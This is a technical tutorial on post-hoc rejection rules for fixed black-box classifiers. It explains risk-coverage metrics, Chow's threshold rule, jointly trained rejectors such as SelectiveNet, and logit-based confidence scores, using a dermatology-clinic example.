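# Post-hoc rejection for black-box classifiers: confidence thresholds and how they fail

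## What it means to let a fixed classifier abstain

Selective classification, or classification with a reject option, lets a classifier withhold some of its predictions. Suppose a dermatology clinic buys an image classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into a fixed list of diagnoses. The vendor keeps the training data, and the clinic cannot change the network's weights. The classifier is right often enough to be useful but wrong too often for the clinic to act on every answer. So the clinic adds a rule that sends a photograph to a dermatologist when the classifier's confidence in its diagnosis falls below some level. Cattelan and Silva (2023) suggest in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that such a rule may be better than either running an underperforming model on everything or shelving it.

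Post-hoc rejection adds an abstention rule to a finished classifier without changing its weights. The clinic's classifier is a black box, meaning the clinic can query it but not retrain it. Some black boxes return a raw number for every class, while others return only a label.

A classifier $h$ maps an input $x$ to a label $h(x)$, and a selector decides whether to release that label. The selector usually consists of a confidence score $g(x)$, which should be higher for predictions more likely to be correct, and a threshold $t$. It accepts the prediction when $g(x) \ge t$ and rejects it otherwise. The standard score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the network assigns to its predicted class, but the definitions apply to any score, including those that are not probabilities.

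Coverage is the share of inputs whose predictions the rule accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted predictions. On $N$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ they are

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge t], \qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne y_i]\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge t]}{\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge t]},$$

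where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. At full coverage the selective risk is just the classifier's ordinary error rate. Mistakes among the rejected cases do not enter it, because the dermatologist never sees those labels as answers.

### Ten predictions

The table lists ten invented predictions, sorted by score, three of which are wrong. In each row, the last two columns give the coverage and selective risk of a threshold that accepts that row and every row above it.

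| Position | Score | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.81 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 25.0% |
| 9 | 0.58 | right | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 30.0% |

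With the threshold at 0.50, the rule accepts nine predictions, two of them wrong, for a selective risk of 22%. Raising the threshold to 0.70 cuts coverage to 70% and risk to 14%. Raising it to 0.90 increases the risk to 25%, because the rule accepts only four predictions and one of them is the mistake at 0.92. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate, but it can also raise it.

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. On real curves, too, risk can rise as coverage shrinks. Cattelan and Silva studied 84 pretrained classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, and found this pattern in one of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose risk never fell below 5%. No threshold could bring that model's error rate down to 2%, while another network, ViT-L/16-384, reached 2% with 61.9% of its predictions still accepted. The problem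 was EfficientNet-V2-XL's confidence score. After Cattelan and Silva retuned the score on held-out images, without changing the model's weights, it reached 2% at 55.3% coverage.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) condenses the curve into one number, and lower is better. On a finite sample it is the average of the selective risks at coverages $1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$, which for the table comes to 0.1532. That figure means little alone. An AURC of 0.05 could come from a flawless ranking of a weak classifier's errors, or from a worthless ranking of the errors of a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time. Two reference points settle which it is. Had the three mistakes taken the three lowest places, the risks would have been zero for the first seven rows and then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, an average of 0.0647. A random order has, on average, the same risk at every coverage, namely the overall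 error rate of 0.30. The normalised AURC (NAURC), which Cattelan and Silva proposed, measures where the score falls between the two:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{\text{error rate} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}} = \frac{0.1532 - 0.0647}{0.3000 - 0.0647} \approx 0.38.$$

A NAURC of 0 means a perfect ranking of errors, and 1 means a random ranking. With MSP as the score, EfficientNet-V2-XL had a NAURC of 0.44, while VGG16, an older and less accurate network, had one of 0.18.

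Not all mistakes weigh the same in the AURC. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrite it as a weighted sum of errors in which the weight depends only on rank. Counting positions from the top, an error at position $p$ adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=p}^{N}\frac{1}{k}.$$

In the table, the mistake at position 4 adds 0.110, the one at position 8 adds 0.034 and the one at position 10 adds 0.010, so the most confident error accounts for more than 70% of the total. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive, and NAURC has the same weighting. They propose AUGRC, which divides the accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones. Under AUGRC, an error at the top of a list of ten weighs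 ten times as much as one at the bottom, compared with 29 times under AURC. On five of the six datasets in their benchmark, switching metrics substantially changed which scores ranked highest.

The objection matters less for the clinic, which fears confident mistakes and will run at a single threshold, than for someone comparing methods in general. A more practical worry is that two risk-coverage curves can cross, so the score with the smaller area may be worse at the coverage the clinic wants. Small samples are also a problem, because Zhou and colleagues show that the usual finite-sample estimates of AURC are in general biased, although they converge on the true value as the sample grows.

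Many papers report a different summary, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (16 of the 21 possible pairs in the table, or 0.76). *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, when two models are equally accurate, one dominates on the ROC curve exactly when it dominates on the risk-coverage curve. But AUROC does not measure the classifier's accuracy, and the ROC curve does not show coverage, which determines how many photographs go to the dermatologist.

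### Chow's rule

The theory of where to put the threshold goes back to Chow (1957), *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, which studied machines that read printed characters, where worn type and noise make some characters ambiguous. Chow looked for the system with the lowest expected loss, or the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the general relation between the error and rejection rates.

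Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection $c$, somewhere between. If the true probability of the predicted class is $p$, accepting the prediction costs $1 - p$ on average and rejecting it costs $c$. Accepting is therefore the better choice whenever $1 - p \le c$, that is, when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \ge 1 - c.$$

If an undetected misdiagnosis is five times as bad as referring a case to a specialist, the clinic should accept every diagnosis that has at least a 0.8 probability of being correct. The clinic needs to know only whether the probability reaches 0.8. Above that threshold, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

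Few buyers can give a value for $c$, particularly when errors harm health and reviews cost money. They are more likely to fix a maximum selective risk and ask for as much coverage as possible, or to fix a minimum coverage (70%, if the dermatologist has time for thirty photographs in a hundred) and ask for the lowest risk. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved that the best rule has the same form under all three formulations, and that this holds for any fixed classifier, however far from optimal. The rule accepts inputs whose conditional risk is below a threshold and rejects those above it, if necessary choosing at random among inputs exactly at the threshold. Only the threshold depends on the formulation. For plain error counting, conditional risk is the probability that this classifier's label for the input is wrong.

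A clinic that wants at most 5% errors among accepted diagnoses can accept some that are less than 95% certain, because the target applies to the average. Easy cases at 99% can offset some at 90%, so with a cut-off of 0.95 the dermatologist would review more cases than the target requires.

All of this assumes true probabilities. A black-box classifier supplies estimates at best, and Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, note that softmax outputs often approximate the true probabilities poorly. With $c = 0.2$ and the scores in the table treated as probabilities, Chow's rule accepts six predictions, one of them wrong, and rejects four, for a total cost of $1 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.8$. A cut-off at 0.93 would have reduced the total to 1.4. Ten cases are far too few to tell whether poor probability estimates or chance caused the difference, but the same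 comparison on a few thousand labelled cases would be informative.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that adjusting a single threshold may not be enough. In their example, two classes overlap along one measurement, and in the overlap the estimated probabilities are too high for one class and too low for the other. Chow's rule then accepts cases of the first class that it should reject and rejects cases of the second that it should accept. Raising the threshold corrects the first error but worsens the second, so recovering the optimal rule requires a separate threshold for each predicted class. They also tested per-class thresholds on remote-sensing images of farmland, using optical and radar measurements to distinguish five crop or soil classes. At rejection rates of up to 20%, accuracy was higher than with a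 single threshold. However, they fitted the thresholds on the test pixels, and five thresholds will fit a given sample more closely than one, so the advantage is probably overstated.

### Ranking and threshold placement

A rejection rule therefore needs a score that ranks the classifier's errors below its correct predictions, and a threshold that gives the accepted predictions the error rate the clinic asked for. Either the score or the threshold can fail while the other succeeds.

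Suppose the clinic wants a selective risk of at most 10%, and the three mistakes in the table had instead been the predictions with the three lowest scores, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.41. The ranking is then perfect, NAURC is 0, and a threshold of 0.70 accepts seven predictions, all correct. Replacing every score with its square root makes the classifier overconfident but preserves the order, so NAURC is still 0. However, the three wrong predictions now score 0.81, 0.76 and 0.64, so the same threshold accepts nine predictions, two of them wrong. That is an error rate of 22%, more than double the clinic's limit.

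In the table as printed, which has a confident mistake at 0.92, a threshold of 0.93 accepts three predictions. All three are correct, so the rule easily meets the clinic's 10% error limit, but coverage is only 30%, where a perfect ranking would have allowed 70%. The threshold is right for this score, but the score ranks the predictions poorly, so the dermatologist has to review more cases.

The clinic can fix a misplaced threshold by choosing a new one on a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples not used in training, but fixing a poor ranking requires a different score. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes the same separation in its bound on how far a selective classifier falls short of perfect ordering. One term is ranking error, and another is the sampling noise from estimating the threshold and the accuracy on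 $n$ examples, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This analysis explains why monotone calibration, which rescales scores to match observed accuracy, often disappoints. It can make a threshold correspond to the accuracy it suggests, but it rarely changes the order of the predictions and so does little for the ranking.

The two are not fully independent, because the ranking limits what any threshold can achieve. For example, no threshold on EfficientNet-V2-XL's original score met the 2% target. An evaluation should still report both. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, reports the relative AURC of each score. For a range of target risks, it also reports the coverage achieved and checks that the risk on held-out data stays within the target.

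### When the data change

The arithmetic so far assumes that next month's photographs will resemble those the clinic used to set its threshold. They may differ in several ways.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes but the relation between input and label, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, the clinic may start seeing older patients whose lesions look different overall, while lesions of the same appearance still carry the same diagnosis. Under class-proportion shift, the proportions of the known classes change. This could happen if general practitioners began to refer only suspicious lesions, making melanoma more common among the clinic's patients. Unknown classes are classes missing from the classifier's list, so every accepted prediction on an input from one of them is wrong. Adding one photograph of an unlisted disease, scored at 0.96, to the table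 would raise the selective risk at a threshold of 0.70 from one in seven to two in eight.

"Label shift" usually means a change in class proportions, but Liang and colleagues use "label-shifted" for samples from unknown classes, which is a different problem with different remedies. They also use "covariate-shifted" more loosely than the strict definition, applying it to any samples from a changed input distribution whose true labels are among the known classes, even if the relation between input and label has changed. Many benchmarks of blurred or otherwise corrupted images use the term in the same loose way.

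## Why jointly trained rejectors do not fit a deployed classifier

The clinic treats its classifier as finished and adds a rejection rule on top of it. A developer who still controls the training can instead train the classifier and the rejector together, so that each adapts to the other. Several papers report that joint training gives a lower selective risk than a threshold on MSP. A buyer of a finished classifier cannot use these methods, and how much that matters depends on what produces the lower risk.

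### How joint training works

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, learn two functions at once. Their problem has two classes, labelled $-1$ and $+1$. The sign of the predictor $h(x)$ gives the label, and the rejector $r(x)$ withholds it whenever $r(x) \le 0$. If a rejection costs $c$, as in Chow's rule, each training example has the loss

$$L(h, r, x, y) = \mathbb{1}[y\,h(x) \le 0]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x) > 0] + c\,\mathbb{1}[r(x) \le 0].$$

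The first term charges 1 for a wrong label that the rejector lets through, and the second charges $c$ for a rejection. The cost has to be below one half, because a coin toss is wrong only half the time and rejecting would otherwise never pay. This loss moves in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Cortes and colleagues therefore minimise a convex function that lies above it,

$$\max\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x) - y\,h(x)\big),\; c\Big(1 - \tfrac{r(x)}{1-2c}\Big),\; 0\right).$$

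The first entry is large when $r(x)$ strongly favours accepting a prediction with the wrong sign, and the second is large when $r(x)$ strongly favours rejecting. If $h$ and $r$ can be any functions, minimising this expression provably gives the same labels and rejections as the optimal rule.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, put both functions into one neural network. A shared body of layers feeds three output heads. The prediction head $h(x)$ gives the class, the selection head $g(x)$ gives a number between 0 and 1, and the auxiliary head $a(x)$ makes a second set of class predictions that only the training uses. The developer fixes a target coverage $\kappa$ in advance. Writing $\ell$ for an ordinary training loss and $\hat\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g(x_i)$ for the coverage on the training examples, the full loss is

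$$\alpha\left[\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(h(x_i), y_i)\,g(x_i)}{\hat\phi} + \lambda \max(0,\, \kappa - \hat\phi)^2\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(a(x_i), y_i).$$

The fraction is a soft version of selective risk. An example with $g(x) = 0.1$ counts a tenth as much as one with $g(x) = 1$, so the prediction head is trained mainly on the examples that the selection head accepts. Without the squared term, minimising the fraction would favour accepting only a handful of the easiest examples, because rejecting the rest carries no penalty. The squared term prevents this by penalising coverage below the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\lambda = 32$, so coverage five points below the target adds 0.08 to the bracket, and coverage twenty points below adds 1.28.

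The last term trains the auxiliary head on every example at full weight. Geifman and El-Yaniv say that without it, the network would focus on part of the training set before its early layers had learned useful features, and would overfit to the wrong part. They give the two halves of the loss equal weight ($\alpha = 0.5$).

A simpler design adds an "abstain" class to the classifier's list. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, derive its loss from betting on horses. A gambler splits a stake among $m$ horses and keeps some of it back. Money on the winner pays $o$ times the bet, the reserve comes back unchanged, and everything else is lost. In a classifier with $m$ classes, the softmax outputs $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are the bets and an extra output $p_{m+1}$ is the reserve. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the gambler's wealth,

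$$-\sum_i \log\big(o\,p_{y_i}(x_i) + p_{m+1}(x_i)\big).$$

The term with $o$ rewards probability on the correct class. Probability on "abstain" limits the damage from a mistake, since a network that puts nothing on the correct class but 0.5 on "abstain" keeps half its stake. Liu and colleagues show that the payoff $o$ is only useful between 1 and $m$, because the best strategy is never to abstain above $m$ and always to abstain below 1.

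Suppose the payoff $o$ is 2 and the likeliest diagnosis for a photograph has a true probability $p$ of at least one half. Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth then puts a reserve of $2(1-p)$ on "abstain", $2p - 1$ on that diagnosis and nothing on the others. The reserve is 0.2 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.8 at $p = 0.6$. *Deep Gamblers* uses validation data to set a threshold on the reserve. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead gives a fixed rule, which accepts a prediction when $o$ times the largest class output exceeds the reserve. Here, that happens when $p$ is above two thirds. In the ideal case, the reserve falls steadily as $p$ rises, so it ranks these predictions exactly as their true probabilities would.

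Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, keep the extra class but tell the network more directly when to use it. Their loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[t_i \log p_{y_i}(x_i) + (1 - t_i)\log p_{m+1}(x_i)\Big],$$

where $t_i$ is a running average of the probability that the network has given to the recorded label of example $i$. It starts at 1, which makes the loss ordinary cross-entropy. If the network keeps giving a blurred photograph's recorded diagnosis a probability of 0.2, $t_i$ drifts down towards 0.2, and about 80% of that photograph's weight in the loss moves to the abstain class.

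Jointly trained rejectors still have the problem of where to set the threshold. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, a SelectiveNet with a target coverage of 75% accepted 80% of the test images at its built-in threshold of $g(x) = 0.5$. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by choosing a new threshold for $g(x)$ on separate, unlabelled images.

### What each method needs

All these losses train the classifier itself. The developer has to compute how the loss changes with each weight (the gradient), adjust the weights, and repeat this many times over the training set. The table compares these requirements with those of two approaches that do not change the classifier.

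| Method | Change to the classifier | Data | When the target changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor-rejector pair | Trained anew, together with a second function | Training set | Train again with the new rejection cost |
| SelectiveNet | Trained anew, with two extra heads | Training set | Train again for the new coverage |
| Deep Gamblers | Trained anew, with one extra output | Training set | Move the threshold |
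| Self-Adaptive Training | Trained anew, with one extra output | Training set | Move the threshold |
| Separate rejector on a frozen classifier | None | Labelled examples with the classifier's answers | Usually train the rejector again |
| Threshold on a returned score | None | Calibration set | Move the threshold |

Liu and colleagues say an advantage of *Deep Gamblers* is that one trained model serves every coverage, since training on a large benchmark such as ImageNet can take weeks. They also say that it needs almost no change to the architecture. Adding one more output is a small change for a developer, but the clinic cannot add it, or SelectiveNet's two heads, because the vendor's interface takes in a photograph and returns class scores, with no access to weights or gradients. Even training a new head on top of the frozen network would require the network's internal activations, which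 the interface does not return either.

Even if the vendor handed over the weights, joint training would change them. If the clinic had already validated the classifier on its own patients, the error rates it measured would no longer apply, and it would have to repeat the validation, including for diagnoses that were never a problem. A threshold leaves the classifier's answers unchanged and only affects which ones the clinic acts on.

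The training data are another obstacle. Liang and colleagues point out that privacy rules typically protect training data in fields such as healthcare and finance, and that typical users of large pretrained models can hardly obtain the original data or afford to retrain. The clinic could fine-tune on its own photographs, but it would probably have far fewer than the vendor did, so it would risk making a good classifier worse to get a better rejector.

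### Training a rejector on a frozen classifier

The clinic can still train a rejector without changing the classifier. It runs the classifier on labelled photographs, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains a second model to predict the mark. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes this sequential approach from training the classifier and rejector together. The sequential approach counts as post-hoc rejection because the classifier's weights stay fixed.

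The labels have to come from data that the classifier did not train on, since a network usually makes few mistakes on its own training examples and a rejector needs mistakes to learn from. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two methods that train the classifier on half of the training data and use the other half to estimate where it makes mistakes, which again requires control over the training. The clinic would use its own archive, where the number of errors limits what the rejector can learn. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, it makes about a hundred mistakes on a thousand labelled photographs, and the rejector has to learn what they have in common.

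*Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023) describes a more expensive case. Language tasks usually have more than one good output, so a reference answer does not settle whether a different output is acceptable. People have to judge each output by hand, and their judgements can't be reused for another model. In classification, a confirmed diagnosis shows whether any classifier's label is correct, so after a vendor update the clinic can run the new version on the same photographs and mark its answers automatically. It would still have to retrain the rejector.

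The paper also warns that training the rejector with ordinary cross-entropy to predict whether the classifier is right or wrong is not proven to give a low rejection loss. It proposes a loss that includes the rejection threshold, which ties the rejector to one rejection cost. According to the 2021 survey, changing the rejection cost usually requires retraining the rejector.

### What the clinic gives up

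Huang and colleagues compare the published error rates on CIFAR-10. The table shows selective risk in percent, and the results for the older methods come from their original papers.

| Coverage | MSP | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

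At 80% coverage, each method accepts 8,000 of the 10,000 test images. That leaves about 84 errors with MSP, 69 with SelectiveNet and a little over 50 with each of the other two. At 70% coverage, the best method and MSP differ by seven errors, and *Deep Gamblers* no longer has an advantage. The gains on this benchmark are real but small in absolute terms.

At full coverage (the top row), the selector rejects nothing, but the two networks with an abstain class already make about 70 fewer mistakes than the ordinary one. At least some of their advantage at lower coverage therefore comes from a more accurate classifier. Liu and colleagues argue that the learned rejection score is not the core of their method, and that the loss helps the network learn a better internal representation of its inputs.

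In 2023 Feng and colleagues tested the selectors more directly. They took jointly trained models, discarded the trained selector and ranked the predictions by the classification scores, as MSP does. They report better results at every coverage and on every dataset they tried, with no added computation. This is evidence against the trained selectors, but not against training with abstention in mind, because the models had still been trained that way. Feng and colleagues improved their results further by adding a penalty during training based on the entropy of the predictions, which a buyer cannot do either.

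Liang and colleagues made a similar comparison for SelectiveNet. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, froze it, and compared its selection head with simple scores computed from its prediction head, so all the scores ranked the same classifier's answers. On CIFAR-10 the selection head did about as well as the logit margin (the gap between the two largest raw class scores), and both beat MSP. On ImageNet the logit margin and MSP were about equal, and both beat the selection head. The results held when the tests included corrupted images.

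The ImageNet result matters more to a buyer because earlier papers on joint training had not tried the full ImageNet training set. However, it comes from one reimplementation of one method, and Liang and colleagues were proposing their own margin scores. They left out methods with an abstain class because it is unclear how to compute MSP fairly when the softmax includes an extra output. They also did not compare SelectiveNet with an ordinary network, so the experiment cannot show whether joint training improved the underlying classifier. The result is useful to the clinic because a score it can compute from the vendor's raw outputs matched or beat a selector that needed the whole training set.

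### When joint training should help

Joint training still has a good theoretical argument behind it. Geifman and El-Yaniv illustrate it with an exam that has ten questions, one per topic, where students choose any five to answer. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who has to study all ten. Likewise, a classifier with limited capacity might do better if it could ignore the inputs it will reject.

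Suppose a model is so small that it can use only one of two measurements to tell two diseases apart. The first measurement is always right for 60% of patients and right half the time for the other 40%. The second is right 85% of the time for everyone. A model trained to answer every case picks the second measurement, because the first would be right only 80% of the time overall. If the clinic then rejects the difficult 40%, the error rate among the rest is still 15%, unless the confidence score can pick out individual mistakes. A jointly trained model could use the first measurement, reject the same patients and make no errors on the rest. Post-hoc rejection cannot recover this gain because the classifier has already discarded the first measurement.

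Cortes and colleagues also argue that a confidence threshold, which is all that Chow's rule needs, can be the wrong rejector when the classifier comes from a limited family. In their example, a linear classifier separates the classes at a point $\theta$ on a line, but the inputs it should reject all lie beyond a second point, $\eta$, to one side of $\theta$. A confidence threshold can only reject a band centred on $\theta$. However, this example supports using a separate rejection function more than it supports joint training, since the clinic could learn $\eta$ with the classifier frozen.

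Most experiments that favour the predictor-rejector pair use small models. Cortes and colleagues report a notable improvement for their kernel methods (a family of classifiers that predates deep networks) over the best earlier confidence-based algorithm. That algorithm also trained its classifier with rejection in the loss, so the result gives little evidence about thresholds on an ordinary classifier. *Boosting with Abstention* (2016), by the same three researchers, reports a significant improvement over two confidence-based algorithms when the predictor and rejector are built together from many simple rules. A modern image network has far more capacity than either kind of model and presumably benefits less from learning only some inputs.

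More recent theory has extended the approach to many classes. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) gives training losses that, when minimised, provably lead to the best predictor and rejector in the limit. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) argues again for the pair and claims that experiments support this. But both papers compare the pair with a single set of scores over the classes plus an abstain option, which is also trained jointly. Beating that design would not show that the pair beats a good post-hoc score on a strong classifier.

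Joint training can also settle on a solution much worse than the best one, as *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) shows for regression rather than classification. If the predictor starts out poor on some inputs, the rejector may learn to exclude them, and training then no longer pushes the predictor to improve there. The paper therefore looks for conditions under which ordinary training on all the data, with the rejector added afterwards, performs just as well as the best joint solution.

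## Computing a confidence score from logits or probabilities

A buyer who cannot train a rejector into the classifier can still choose how to compute a confidence score from its outputs. MSP is the usual choice, but several other formulas use the same outputs, take almost no compute and can rank the same predictions differently. Switching formulas cuts NAURC by more than half on some networks, but on others no alternative beats MSP.

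### Six scores

For each input, a network with $K$ classes produces logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. In the table, $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest logits, and $p_{(1)}$ is the largest probability. The last two columns apply each formula to two invented photographs, each with four possible diagnoses. Photograph A has the logits (2, 1, −5, −5), so one diagnosis is close to the predicted one and the other two are far below it. Photograph B has the logits (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the other three diagnoses are all 1.5 below the predicted one.

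| Score | Formula | What it leaves out | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | $p_{(1)}$ | How the other classes share the rest | 0.730 | 0.599 |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | Which class is the predicted one | −0.592 | −1.114 |
| Gini score | $\sum_k p_k^2 - 1$ | Which class is the predicted one | −0.395 | −0.588 |
| Maximum logit | $z_{(1)}$ | All the other classes | 2 | 2 |
| Energy | $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | How the classes share the total | 2.315 | 2.512 |
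| Logit margin | $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$ | Every class below the runner-up | 1 | 1.5 |

Negative entropy and the Gini score measure how concentrated the whole distribution is. Both fall when the remaining probability spreads over more of the other diagnoses, even if the probability of the predicted diagnosis stays the same. The effect is weaker for the Gini score because it squares each probability, so small ones add almost nothing.

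The energy score (strictly, the negative of the energy) comes from research on detecting unknown classes. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log \text{MSP} = \text{maximum logit} - \text{energy},$$

so MSP compares two quantities that say little about errors when taken alone. Photograph B has the higher energy because its three rivals add to the total, although rivals are a reason for doubt. Maximum logit and energy also depend on an arbitrary offset. Adding 10 to every logit of one photograph leaves its probabilities unchanged but raises both scores by 10. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does nothing to fix the offset.

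Cattelan and Silva trace the logit margin to a 1990 system for reading handwritten zip codes, which was apparently the first real application to reject predictions using a score computed from the logits.

The Gini score is often called DOCTOR, after a 2021 method with two variants. One rejects a prediction when $1 - \sum_k p_k^2 > \gamma \sum_k p_k^2$ and so accepts it when $\sum_k p_k^2$ is at least $1/(1+\gamma)$. The other replaces the sum of squares with MSP, so it gives the same ranking as MSP. This variant and MSP nevertheless had different results in the original DOCTOR experiments. Cattelan and Silva suspect numerical imprecision, because those experiments tried only a limited number of thresholds. Using every distinct score as a threshold avoids the problem.

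### Why the scale of the logits matters

Dividing the softmax formula through by its largest term gives

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-(z_{(1)} - z_j)}},$$

where the sum runs over the classes other than the predicted one. Each rival adds a term that shrinks as its distance from the top grows. For A the sum is 0.37, nearly all of it from the close rival. For B the three rivals add 0.22 each, for a total of 0.67, so B has the lower MSP.

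Multiplying all the logits by 4 changes no predicted label, but the sum falls to 0.018 for A and to 0.007 for B. MSP is now 0.982 for A and 0.993 for B, reversing their order. A threshold between the two values would accept only A before scaling and only B after. The logit margin grows from 1 to 4 for A and from 1.5 to 6 for B, and is larger for B at every scale.

Liang and colleagues consider this sensitivity to scale a critical problem for MSP and other softmax-based scores, and propose margin scores computed from the raw logits instead. The two approaches meet in the limit. As the scale grows, the runner-up dominates the sum, and Cattelan and Silva show that MSP then approaches

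$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s\,(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})}},$$

where $s$ is the scale. This expression rises with the margin, so it ranks predictions exactly as the margin does. Negative entropy and the Gini score have the same limiting order.

The required scale $s$ depends on the number of classes $K$. The sum for an input with margin $m$ lies between $e^{-sm}$ and $(K-1)e^{-sm}$, so if two inputs' margins differ by $d$, MSP must rank them in the same order as the margin once $s$ exceeds $\ln(K-1)/d$. For A and B, that threshold is $\ln 3 / 0.5$, or about 2.2. With 1,000 classes and the same difference in margins, the required scale could be nearly 14. MSP and the margin can therefore rank many pairs differently on a network with many classes.

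Which order is better depends on how reliable the probabilities are. If the original softmax probabilities were correct, A would be right 73% of the time and B 60%, so Chow's rule would favour A. The margin can do better only when the probabilities of the lower-ranked classes are so unreliable that including them adds more noise than information.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling lets the user tune the scale of the logits by dividing each one by a positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. Setting $T = 0.25$ is the same as multiplying by 4, as above. Low temperatures make MSP behave more like the margin, and high temperatures give more weight to classes whose logits are far below the highest one.

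The user then has to choose $T$ using labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on. The usual choice is the temperature that gives the recorded labels the highest likelihood, which is a way to calibrate the probabilities. Cattelan and Silva instead pick the temperature with the lowest AURC. For each candidate, they divide the logits by $T$, recompute MSP for every tuning image, sort the images by MSP and calculate the AURC. The AURC changes in jumps as the images change order, so gradient methods do not work, and they try all 300 values from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01. The best temperature was generally between 0 and 1.

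With only two classes, the sum in the MSP formula has a single term, so no temperature can change the order of the inputs. MSP, negative entropy, the Gini score and the logit margin all rank them identically. If the clinic's classifier only separated melanoma from everything else, choosing among these four scores or tuning a temperature would bring no benefit.

### Centred p-norm normalisation

A second transformation gives each input its own scale. Cattelan and Silva subtract the mean logit $\mu$ from every logit of an input, divide by the size of the resulting vector, and take the largest entry as the score:

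$$g(x) = \frac{z_{(1)} - \mu}{\left(\sum_{k} |z_k - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}.$$

The divisor is the $p$-norm. With $p = 2$ it is the ordinary length of a vector, and as $p$ grows it depends more and more on the largest entries. The user tunes only $p$, and trying a few whole numbers up to 10 is enough.

For photograph A, the mean logit is −1.75 and the centred logits are 3.75, 2.75, −3.25 and −3.25. With $p = 4$, the norm is 4.68, so the score is 3.75/4.68, or 0.80. For photograph B, the centred logits are 1.125, −0.375, −0.375 and −0.375, the norm is 1.135, and the score is 0.99. Multiplying all the logits by 4 would multiply both the numerator and the norm by 4, so neither score would change.

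Raising $p$ works much like lowering the temperature. MSP at temperature $T$ produces the same ranking as replacing the logits with $e^{z_k}$ and dividing the largest entry by the $p$-norm, with $p = 1/T$. Skipping the exponential helps when a network has many classes, because most centred logits then lie close to zero and raising them to the power $p$ nearly eliminates their contribution. Cattelan and Silva measured the effect on EfficientNet-B3, an ImageNet classifier. Under plain MSP, the classes ranked hundredth and lower together had about twice the influence of the runner-up. Their combined influence fell to 0.005 times the runner-up's with a tuned temperature, and to 0.024 times with the $p$-norm. A very low temperature can suppress classes close to the top one along with the low-ranked classes. The $p$-norm removes the low-ranked classes without reducing the influence of large logits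 as much.

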